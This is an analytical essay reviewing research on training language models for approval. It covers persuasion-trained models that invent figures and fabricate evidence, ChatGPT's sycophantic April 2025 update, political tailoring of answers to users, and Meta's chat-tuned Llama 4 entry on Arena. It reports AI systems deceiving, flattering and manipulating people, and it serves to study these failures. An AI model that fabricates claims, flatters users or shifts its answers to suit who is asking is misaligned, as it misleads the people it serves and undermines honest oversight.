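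An instruction caused this behaviour, not training on approval, but it shows that recent models can turn a customer's weakness into an argument, a skill that training on clicks could reward. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol hardly followed such instructions, promoting the operator's option in at most 2.1% of its replies. That is reassuring about instructions but less so about training, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct also behaved well with therapy users until the researchers trained it on those users' approval.

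## Campaign messages trained on simulated voters

Unlike the therapy chatbot's answers, a candidate's public message is the same for everyone who reads it. In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), El and Zou trained language models to write such messages. The trained models won more votes from simulated voters, and their messages contained more invented figures and more populist language. But the published results don't show which voters the models won over.

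### How the training worked

El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 biographies of political candidates for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each biography, the model was told to write two competing campaign messages that were as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the facts. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 voters, each based on a short description, and each voter chose one of the two messages. The voters were not a typical electorate, and the two sample descriptions that El and Zou publish are of film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

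In rejection fine-tuning, the researchers threw away the losing message and trained the model to imitate the one most personas preferred. A message that won 11–9 counted as much as one that won 20–0. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the personas had written about the two messages, on the idea that a voter's reasons contain more information than a vote.

The model can't target voters under either method, because its instructions contain only the candidate's biography. Any extra votes must come from messages that appeal broadly or favour a bloc of voters.

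### The election results

El and Zou tested each trained model by having the personas choose between its messages and those of the untrained model. Equally matched models would each get 50% of the vote. They used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to check the messages for disinformation and populism.

| Model and method | Share of vote | Messages with disinformation | Messages with populism |
|---|---|---|---|
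| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% (up 22.3%) | 26.7% → 30.0% (up 12.5%) |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% (up 26.8%) | 26.7% → 29.9% (up 11.9%) |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% (up 26.2%) | 23.0% → 24.4% (up 6.2%) |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% (up 26.2%) | 23.0% → 25.0% (up 8.5%) |

In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different runs. The vote gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while both increases come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The mismatch doesn't overturn the finding, since disinformation and populist rhetoric rose in all four runs. Disinformation rose slightly more in the Llama run, by 26.2%.

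The relative figures make the changes sound larger than they were. The 22.3% rise in disinformation amounts to about 13 more messages out of 1,024, and the 12.5% rise in populism to about 34. The vote gain is also modest, as the trained model's 54.9% share is about 11 of every 20 votes.

The disinformation measure is also narrower than its name suggests, because it counts only messages with numbers or other quantitative claims that weren't in the prompt. It could include a harmless estimate of a candidate's years in office but would miss an invented endorsement. For populism, GPT-4o looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which aren't necessarily false. For each measure, El and Zou checked 20 messages by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18. Twenty messages are too few to tell whether GPT-4o wrongly flags 1% or 5% of innocent messages, and the difference matters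 because it flags only about 6% in total.

The same researchers ran similar contests over sales pitches and social media posts. The headline result for sales also combines figures from two training runs. Llama gained 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%, came with text feedback. The headline social media figures come from a single run, in which Qwen gained 7.5 points and posts with invented numbers rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama also gained votes on social media, but its rate of invented numbers fell under both methods.

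Real people judged only the sales pitches. In 925 choices by 38 participants, they preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the simulation's 55.9%. This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini can stand in for shoppers, on average, in that task. It doesn't establish whether the model can stand in for voters, because people bring party loyalties to an election that they don't bring to shopping.

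### Stronger training, with a single listener

Later work supports the general finding that training for persuasion can encourage fabrication. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify than in a campaign message. The model had three turns to persuade a simulated juror, and its reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting.

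For the smaller model, training raised the average change in a sceptical juror, who started at 10%, from 49 points to 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication occurred in 73% of trials with a juror who started at 50%, and in nearly all trials with the sceptical juror. It also spread to simulated house sales and nutrition advice, which the models had not been trained on.

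The prosecutor had no rival, so this effect can occur without competition. El and Zou attribute theirs to competition, but in training, each of their model's messages competed only with another message from the same model. Any reward for persuasion might have had the same result. Testing this would require training a second copy of the model on ratings of single messages and comparing the two copies.

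Wei and colleagues also found that honest methods, including logical argument, were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish these methods from dishonest ones. When the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward for each dishonest or coercive tactic, the models used less than half as many of these tactics as before training. They also became only about a quarter more persuasive, a much smaller gain than without the penalty. Teaching the models to recognise fabrications barely changed how many of these tactics they used.

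There is some evidence against a general trade-off between success and good behaviour. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), AI agents traded memes in a simulated market, and agents that avoided harmful memes tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.37. But this correlation is across different models and conditions, so it doesn't show how training any one model for profit would change it.

### How few voters could produce the result

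Neither experiment distinguishes broad appeal from favouring one bloc of raters, because Wei and colleagues used one juror at a time and El and Zou's main results pool all 20 personas.

A rough calculation shows how much the pooling could hide. Suppose the trained Qwen model imitated the winning messages exactly. Its rise in populism from 26.7% to 30.0% is then what we would expect if populist messages beat non-populist ones in 58% of training contests. At least three quite different electorates would produce about that figure:

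- All 20 personas choose the populist message 52% of the time.
- One persona always chooses it, and the other 19 vote as if by coin toss.
- Twelve personas choose it 60% of the time, and eight choose it only 41% of the time.

Only the first case shows broad appeal. In the second, a single enthusiast shifts the model towards populism because nobody else's vote depends on it, which is a small-scale version of the swing-voter result. The third is ordinary favouring of a majority bloc. The 58% is only a rough guide, because the calculation ignores all other differences between messages and real training copies winning messages imperfectly. But the calculation shows that very little agreement among the voters is enough to change the model's output slightly.

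One of El and Zou's examples looks like an appeal to one bloc of voters. Before training, the model's message described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while after training it attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Among real voters, conservatives would probably prefer the second version and progressives would like it much less. It is not known whether Dorothy and the other simulated voters divided this way.

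### The demographic profiles

In an appendix, El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different set of voters, each defined by five randomly assigned characteristics: age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the country. The appendix again reports only pooled votes, although these characteristics would have been a natural basis for comparing groups.

Vote gains were larger than before: 4.0 and 4.9 points for Qwen, and 5.5 and 7.1 for Llama. Populism rose in every run, by 14% to 25%. Disinformation did not rise on average. In Qwen's run with rejection fine-tuning, it fell from 6.6% to 5.8% of messages, yet that run gained more votes than the one that produced the headline disinformation figure. Winning votes therefore did not require inventing numbers, and how often training leads a model to invent them seems to depend on the audience.

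El and Zou suggest that populist language rose with both audiences because it "appeals broadly across demographic strata". Supporting the claim of broad appeal would require votes from each demographic group.

The appendix also gives a reason to doubt the smaller effects. Before training, 23.0% of Llama's messages were populist in the first experiment and 20.9% in the second, although its instructions didn't mention the audience in either. Something other than training, perhaps a change in settings or in how GPT-4o judged the messages, can evidently move the rate by two points. That is about as much as training Llama on text feedback raised it in the first experiment.

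### Counting the votes by persona

If the researchers recorded which persona cast each vote, a re-analysis could settle the matter for these simulated voters. If each persona judged all 1,024 test contests, the share of its votes going to the trained model would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the model appealed equally to all 20 personas, their shares would cluster around 54.9% with about that much spread. Several shares well below 50% would show that the trained model had lost some voters while gaining others.

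To find blocs, the analyst should sort the personas by how they voted in the training contests and measure each bloc's group gain in the test contests. Using the same votes for both steps would make chance differences look like blocs. The analyst could then check whether one bloc supplied the extra votes in contests where only the trained model's message was populist. A stronger test would be to replace some of that bloc with other personas and retrain the model. If the model's messages become less populist, the bloc was helping to cause the populism.

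GPT-4o-mini played all 20 voters. If it favours certain phrases whatever persona it is playing, the voters will seem to agree, and messages containing those phrases will appear to have broad appeal. El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated audience may reward messages that match its own style. Having a different model play the same 20 voters would help to separate the personas' preferences from GPT-4o-mini's.

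Giving the personas political views changes the results of simulations of this kind. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had six small models rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a left- or right-leaning social media user would be to endorse different texts. Some of the texts used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear.

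| News passages | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without these techniques | 3.15 | 3.39 | 3.27 |
| With these techniques | 3.04 | 3.55 | 3.29 |

With equal numbers of left- and right-leaning users, the average rating rises slightly even though the left-leaning users are less pleased. A campaign that trained on the average would have a small incentive to use the techniques. With tweets about the war in Ukraine, however, the left-leaning users' rating fell from 3.36 to 2.41 and the right-leaning users' stayed at 3.43, so the same campaign would learn to avoid the techniques. The passages with and without them covered different material, which may explain some of the difference.

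But simulated partisans do not reliably answer as real ones do. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared three newer models with people who had answered the same American surveys. Party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones, and simulated members of the same party answered too much alike. A re-analysis by party would therefore tend to exaggerate any favouring of one party over another and miss blocs within each party. Making the personas answer more randomly reduced the problem, but they then often changed their answers when asked again.

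The wording of a persona can also create or remove a political divide. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), simulated users based on a US election survey chose whom to follow on a Twitter-like site. With full descriptions, the users split almost completely by party. The researchers then removed statements of party membership, past vote, and love or hatred of political figures, but kept each user's ideology. Links between the parties rose to nearly the level found in studies of real Twitter networks. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini, which El and Zou used to simulate their voters.

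Re-analysing the existing votes would show how the gain was divided among 20 characters played by one model. To learn whether populist messages win over real voters across camps or in only one, researchers would have to show both versions to people whose politics they know, as others have done with microtargeted messages. El and Zou's sales test had 38 participants, but an election version would need many more to compare the camps.

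## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the users who click thumbs up

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals that trained ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. The episode is a real-world counterpart to the experiment with simulated therapy users, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which users clicked thumbs up.

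### The update and its tests

In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, and OpenAI updated its personality every few months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these updates used several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

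It is uncertain how much users' clicks contributed to the problem, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without them. A *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives them a larger role. It reports that teams inside the company traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

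OpenAI had checked the update in three ways that bear on sycophancy.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | Clicks, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Behaviour and tone in hands-on use | Some felt that it was slightly off |

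The A/B test was a weak check on the new signal because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs up and down. A model trained to earn thumbs up would probably do well even if they were a misleading signal. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the new version were also more likely to come back daily, but flattery could explain that.

Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about the change in tone. Three employees told the *Times* that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In either case, the company gave more weight to users' approval than to the experts' warning.

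OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April and finished about a day later. But chief executive Sam Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and these included the version OpenAI restored.

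OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good, to test specifically for sycophancy, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users try new versions early. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to favour long-term satisfaction over immediate reactions and to offer a choice of personalities, since no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

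### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI penalised sycophancy when training GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster main model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the main model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The live figures are more reassuring, because a model trained against a sycophancy score may also learn to flatter users in ways the scorer misses.

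OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related problem, users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, which OpenAI tests with long simulated conversations. Astra did better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error and checks whether the new model repeats it. This is a safer way to use complaints, because they help identify what to test, but the user's pleasure or annoyance doesn't decide what counts as a good answer.

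None of this shows which users liked the April update. The split between free and paying users describes how often GPT-5 was sycophantic, not how much either group approved of it. OpenAI's two posts on the episode give no approval figures by group. The episode is therefore good evidence that training made ChatGPT agree with users and flatter them more, but not that it favoured one group of users over another.

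Users may have been divided over the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that A/B testers liked it while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it, and that some people later found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. These reactions could come from two groups with opposite tastes. But the same person might enjoy compliments on the first day and be sick of them by the third, which a short A/B test would miss. And with 500 million users, there would be 500,000 complaints even if only one user in a thousand complained. Approval figures for the same users over several weeks would help distinguish these explanations.

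### An election with very low turnout

Almost no users rate responses, but some rate hundreds of them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, so even if each involved a different developer, around two-thirds of the developers never rated anything.

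A group's weight in the pooled clicks therefore depends on its size, how much its members use the chatbot and how readily they click. Suppose 10% of users love flattery and rate 5% of the replies they get, while the other 90% dislike it and rate 0.5%. If everyone receives the same number of replies, then out of 100,000 flattering replies the first group gives 500 thumbs up and the second gives 450 thumbs down. That makes 53% of the clicks thumbs up, although 90% of users dislike flattery. If each user in the first group also uses the chatbot twice as much as each user in the second, the share rises to 69%.

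It is unknown whether real turnout is this lopsided. Nam and colleagues don't report which developers clicked, and professional programmers may differ from ChatGPT's users anyway. There is some reason to worry about heavy users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though the study doesn't establish that heavy use caused them. If heavy users click on the same share of replies as others do, they have more influence on training because they receive more replies.

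The group of users who leave ratings can also change without anyone noticing. Sharma and colleagues found that, among Claude conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell how much of this came from changes in the conversations and how much from changes in who was leaving ratings.

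Inferring feedback from what users type, rather than from clicks, would draw on a different group of users. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to detect approval or annoyance in the developers' next messages, and found it in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had a click. Negative reactions outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise found that praise was rare in two public collections of chatbot conversations. An AI company that trained on typed reactions would therefore mostly be training its model to avoid complaints. This might discourage flattery, or it might only teach the model to avoid provoking anyone.

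### How a lean towards agreement grows

Training can increase sycophancy even when raters usually prefer to be corrected. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the exact condition for this under the standard RLHF objective. When a user states a false belief, training makes agreement more common if the average of e^(reward/β) is higher for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user. When β is small, this average depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring answers, so agreement grows if it is over-represented among them, whatever agreeing answers typically score.

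Suppose the starting model corrects the user 80% of the time and agrees the other 20%. Every correction has a reward of 1. Most agreeing answers are clumsy and have a reward of 0, but a fifth are so charming that they have a reward of 2. The average reward for agreeing is therefore only 0.4.

| | Average of e^(reward/β), agreeing | Average of e^(reward/β), correcting | How often the trained model agrees |
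|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 20% |
| β = 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 17% |
| β = 0.5 | 11.7 | 7.4 | 28% |
| β = 0.1 | 97 million | 22,000 | 99.9% |

Gentle training reduces sycophancy here, but harder training on the same rewards makes it nearly universal. A developer who checked only the average reward would expect the opposite. If the starting model almost never agrees, though, moderate training has little agreement to amplify, as with any other rare answer.

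Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and the reward models scored them. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. These reward models therefore favoured correction more often than not, but none was trained on clicks from ChatGPT users, which may favour agreement more.

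Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs button. They did not test this, but simple arithmetic shows why it is plausible. Suppose users divide evenly between two political camps, and people prefer an answer that matches their own politics 70% of the time. If strangers from both camps rate the answers, agreeing with the person who asked wins half the time, so training does not encourage it. If the people who asked do the rating, agreement wins 70% of the time. Training on those ratings with β at 0.1 would take a model from agreeing half the time to agreeing more than 99.9% of the time.

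Strangers may also favour answers that agree with the user. A 2023 paper on sycophancy, also led by Mrinank Sharma, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. Politeness may be part of the reason, since an answer that supports a belief can seem kind even to someone who doesn't share that belief.

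### Answers that depend on who is asking

Researchers at Anthropic led by Ethan Perez showed in 2022 that language models tend to repeat a user's preferred answer, and found evidence that RLHF can make this worse. Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones still adjust their political answers to the user.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions from American, British and Australian election surveys, with and without a short biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's politics, race, gender, age and education. In all eight models that gave enough usable answers, liberal and conservative biographies moved the answers in opposite directions. The gap between the two, on a five-point scale, was 0.61 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and between 0.83 and 1.48 for the six open-weight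 models. Race, gender, age and education had little effect.

A model can also pick up a user's politics from vocabulary. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models the same questions in each side's preferred terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Some of these reversals may come from slight differences in what the terms mean rather than from a guess about the user.

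Models' reactions to a user's identity are distinct from their reactions to the user's opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on short news items. They added a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both or neither, and three AI judges scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The description alone moved every model's answers towards the politics it implied. The gap between answers to left- and right-leaning users ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5.

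The models that reacted most to a user's identity tended to react least to the user's opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5 moved 5.2 points against the opinion it was given. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both moved to the right. This looks more like stereotyping than vote-seeking, because a vote-seeking chatbot would have taken account of what the user had just written.

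There are reasons to be cautious about the sizes of these shifts. Fu and colleagues told the models they were writing for a user with the given background, which encourages them to tailor their answers, and the descriptions included the user's party leanings. Two of the three judges were also among the models being tested. In a check of 100 answers to users who gave both an identity and an opinion, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.63.

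### When agreement is targeting

A chatbot that calls every business plan brilliant isn't targeting anyone, although it may favour the users who most enjoy flattery. A chatbot that agrees with everyone is harder to classify, because the same rule gives different users different answers. If a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the chatbot agrees, anyone who wrote the same sentence would get the same reply. That is sycophancy, but it is a response to the claim rather than to the type of person. If a liberal and a conservative ask in identical words whether to raise the minimum wage, and the chatbot uses information about them to recommend opposite policies, it is targeting. A political opinion in the question can lead to either kind of response, since it is both a claim and a cue about the user.

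Memory can turn the first kind of agreement into the second, because an opinion the user gave last month becomes a cue for today's answer. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The political tests used finished models, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that finding the cause of the differences would require comparing the same model at successive stages of training. OpenAI could have made such a comparison in April 2025, when it had versions of GPT-4o from before and after it added the click signal, by giving both versions the same questions with different biographies attached.

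## Llama 4 and the voters of Arena

Arena ranks models by pooled votes, so a developer can climb its leaderboard by giving the site's visitors answers they enjoy, even if other people would not want them. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, which took second place, while the version it released to the public came 32nd. Nobody has shown which voters accounted for the gap in rank, because Arena's public data do not identify them. Researchers looking for voting blocs have instead sorted the votes by the language and topic of the prompt.

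### Two versions of Maverick

Meta's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, advertised a score of 1417 on Arena but credited it to "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that testers soon found large differences between Maverick's performance on Arena and elsewhere.

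*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares the two versions' answers trait by trait. A score of 1 means the Arena version always showed more of a trait, −1 means it always showed less, and 0 means there was no consistent difference.

| Trait | Arena version compared with released version |
|---|---|
| Longer answers | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Compliments on the user's question | 0.92 |
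| More emotion | 0.87 |
| Refusals | −0.02 |
| Keeping to the requested format | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |

Arena can adjust its ranking for some of these traits with a setting called style control. This adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, which attribute part of a model's success to style. Suppose voters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A 400-point lead on Arena's scale means odds of 10 to 1, so length alone would give the wordier model a lead of about 70 points, which style control subtracts.

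The chat-tuned Maverick fell from second place to fifth with style control on. The released version ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only part of the difference between the two versions. Tone may explain some of the rest, since a compliment can win votes without making an answer much longer. But ranks exaggerate the difference, because the scores of neighbouring models are often very close, as The Decoder points out.

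Style control cannot show whether the chat-tuned version favoured a particular group of voters, because it estimates one average effect of style for all voters. If half of them prefer long answers and the other half prefer short ones just as strongly, the estimated effect of length is zero and style control makes no adjustment for it.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the chat-tuned version's contests, with their prompts, answers and votes. In a statement that Willison also reproduced, Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, and promised to tighten its own policies. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said the quality users saw was uneven because services were still setting the model up, and denied that Meta had trained it on test questions. Neither point explains why Meta entered a different version from the one it released.

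### Testing in private

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, that a handful of developers could privately test several variants on Arena's voters and withdraw the scores they didn't like. In their most extreme case, quoted in the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta tested 27 models in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

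Part of the advantage of private testing is luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical models, and each score has a margin of error of 27 points, as in one case that Arena cites in its reply to Singh and colleagues. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 28 points too high, enough to turn an even match into a predicted win rate of 54%. The error shrinks with more votes. Arena calculates a boost of about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and notes that the boost disappears as new votes come in. It also objects that Singh and colleagues' estimate of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily.

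The rest of the advantage comes from real differences between the variants, so new votes do not remove it. A developer who tests 27 models learns which of them Arena's voters like best. Choosing a model this way is optimisation on pooled approval, even if the developer never trains on the votes. Arena replies that any sizeable boost must come from "substantial model improvements", and that helping developers find their best models is a good thing. But its leaderboard ranks models by their popularity with voters, so if compliments win votes, a model that compliments users more counts as improved.

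Arena first responded by stressing that the leaderboard shows only the score of the model a developer releases. This disappointed Willison, who thinks that letting companies submit dozens of models and publish only the winner encourages them to game the ranking.

Singh and colleagues also argue that developers have unequal access to Arena's votes, which they can use as training data. They estimate that adding this data could improve a model's results by up to 112%. According to Arena, they measured this gain on Arena-Hard, where an AI judges responses to 500 fixed prompts, rather than on human votes. The figure is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to score higher with that judge than that it would rank higher on the leaderboard.

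Arena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it shows the best models to voters more often, and acknowledges that the biggest companies often have several of them. The same rules can therefore give some developers many more votes to learn from.

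One of Arena's planned changes was to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if more than ten models had been in private testing at once. The new votes would correct for lucky scores, but a developer could still choose the variant whose style best suited Arena's voters.

### Sorting the votes by language

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, so the votes come from people with very different needs. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They conclude that the single ranking hides disagreement between groups of voters whose members agree with each other.

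Moondra and colleagues first point to the share of votes that cancel out, meaning that another voter chose the opposite way between the same two models. Their abstract gives this share as nearly two-thirds, while the body of the paper gives 72.28%. Neither figure is surprising. If voters split 60–40 over every pair of models, 80% of the votes cancel, whether the 40% are a bloc with its own tastes or everyone chooses a little erratically. A share of 72% means that the more popular model in each pair won 64% of the votes on average. They acknowledge that Arena also makes close contests more common by pairing models of similar rank.

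They also exaggerate how close the leading models are. Only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's site when they checked, and they infer that the first would beat the fiftieth just 53% of the time. The figure is 57% on the scale they describe, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. Whether these models are statistically indistinguishable, as they claim, depends on the number of votes. With 10,000 votes between two models, even a 53% win rate would be a very reliable lead.

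Their most striking result is that five rankings together "cover" over 96% of the votes, while the pooled ranking covers 21%. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner at least a certain probability of winning, which appears to be 65% for this result. They fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings, one to all the votes and the others to groups of votes that shared a language, a language family, a task or some combination of these. They then used an algorithm to build a small set of rankings, adding at each step the one that covered the most votes not yet covered.

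This measure is too easy to satisfy to show that the vast majority of users belong to one of five "preference clusters", as Moondra and colleagues conclude. Suppose someone wrote down five rankings at random, with wide gaps between the scores. Each would put the winner of a given vote above the loser half the time, so the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. A ranking and its exact reverse would cover every vote. The pooled ranking does badly on this measure largely because its scores are close together, so it seldom gives any model a 65% chance of winning.

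The five rankings that the computer chose at the 65% threshold are also unlikely to represent five blocs of voters. They come from Thai prompts, Dutch prompts calling for creativity, Japanese mathematics prompts, Arabic coding prompts and Romanian prompts that need specialist knowledge. None comes from prompts in English, the most common language, so an English speaker's vote counts as covered if it happens to agree with, for example, the Thai ranking.

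Moondra and colleagues used a similar method to choose portfolios, small sets of models meant to give most voters at least one they like. They report that six well-chosen models cover twice as many votes as the top six on the pooled ranking. But nobody on Arena compared six models at once, so they had to guess each voter's opinion of the other models from the rankings that fitted that person's vote. They also seem to have measured coverage differently between portfolios, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first choice in two of them, covers 10.6% of votes on its own in one and 16.2% in the other.

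### Skill and small samples

The rankings for individual languages are better evidence of disagreement. They fitted the votes in their own language much more closely than the pooled ranking did. The overall top five models moved by between 5 and 14 places on average from one language family to another, and xAI's Grok 4, third overall, ranked last of the 52 models for the family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

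Small samples could produce much of this. Moondra and colleagues fitted a ranking to each group with at least 50 votes and tested it on the same votes. With 50 votes and 52 models, the average model takes part in fewer than two contests. A model that wins all its contests gets a very high score and one that loses them all gets a very low one, so the ranking fits those 50 votes almost perfectly but might predict the next 50 no better than chance.

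They also fitted rankings to random groups of votes and to votes grouped by hour, and found much smaller gaps between the models' scores. This suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation, but only if those groups were as small as the language groups, because a random group of several thousand votes would have small gaps anyway. They also found that the pooled ranking fits languages with few votes about as well as languages with many. This supports the pooled ranking, but it doesn't show that the separate rankings for languages with few votes are reliable. A more direct check would be to fit each language's ranking to most of its votes and test it on the remainder.

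Even if voters in different languages reliably rank models differently, they may still share the same standards, because they see different answers and models are better at some languages than others. If a model writes clumsy Thai, Thai speakers will vote against it, and so would an English speaker who learned Thai. Moondra and colleagues themselves describe language as the driving factor in the models' performance.

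To separate the models' skill from the raters' taste, researchers could ask people who speak both Thai and English to judge the same models in both languages. If a person's ranking changes with the language, the likely reason is that the models' skill differs between languages. If bilingual people and other English speakers disagree about the same English answers, taste is the more likely reason.

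Differences in skill still matter to the people who get worse answers, but a developer could improve a model's Thai without making its English worse.

Another difficulty is that each language group is made up of votes rather than people, so one enthusiast could have cast most of the 50 votes in a small language. A Polish programmer who writes prompts in English also counts as an English speaker. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that leaderboards of this kind are also vulnerable to organised voting.

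### Who voted for Maverick?

Voters who used different languages may have disagreed about Maverick. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the four most common prompt languages in the same dataset. Most voters with English prompts preferred two rival models to Maverick, while most voters with Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts preferred Maverick.

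| Contest | English prompts | Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Maverick against Gemma 3 | Gemma 3 ahead (64 votes) | Maverick ahead in each (8, 13 and 13 votes) |
| Maverick against Mistral Medium | Mistral Medium ahead (127 votes) | Maverick ahead in each (19, 30 and 14 votes) |

This seems to be the released version, since Khalaf and colleagues list the chat-tuned one separately. The result is also weak because they selected the pairs of models with the most disagreement from the 253 possible pairs of 23 models. When two models are evenly matched in every language, one will lead in English and the other in the remaining three languages about one time in eight by chance. If only 50 of the 253 pairs were evenly matched, we would expect about six such splits.

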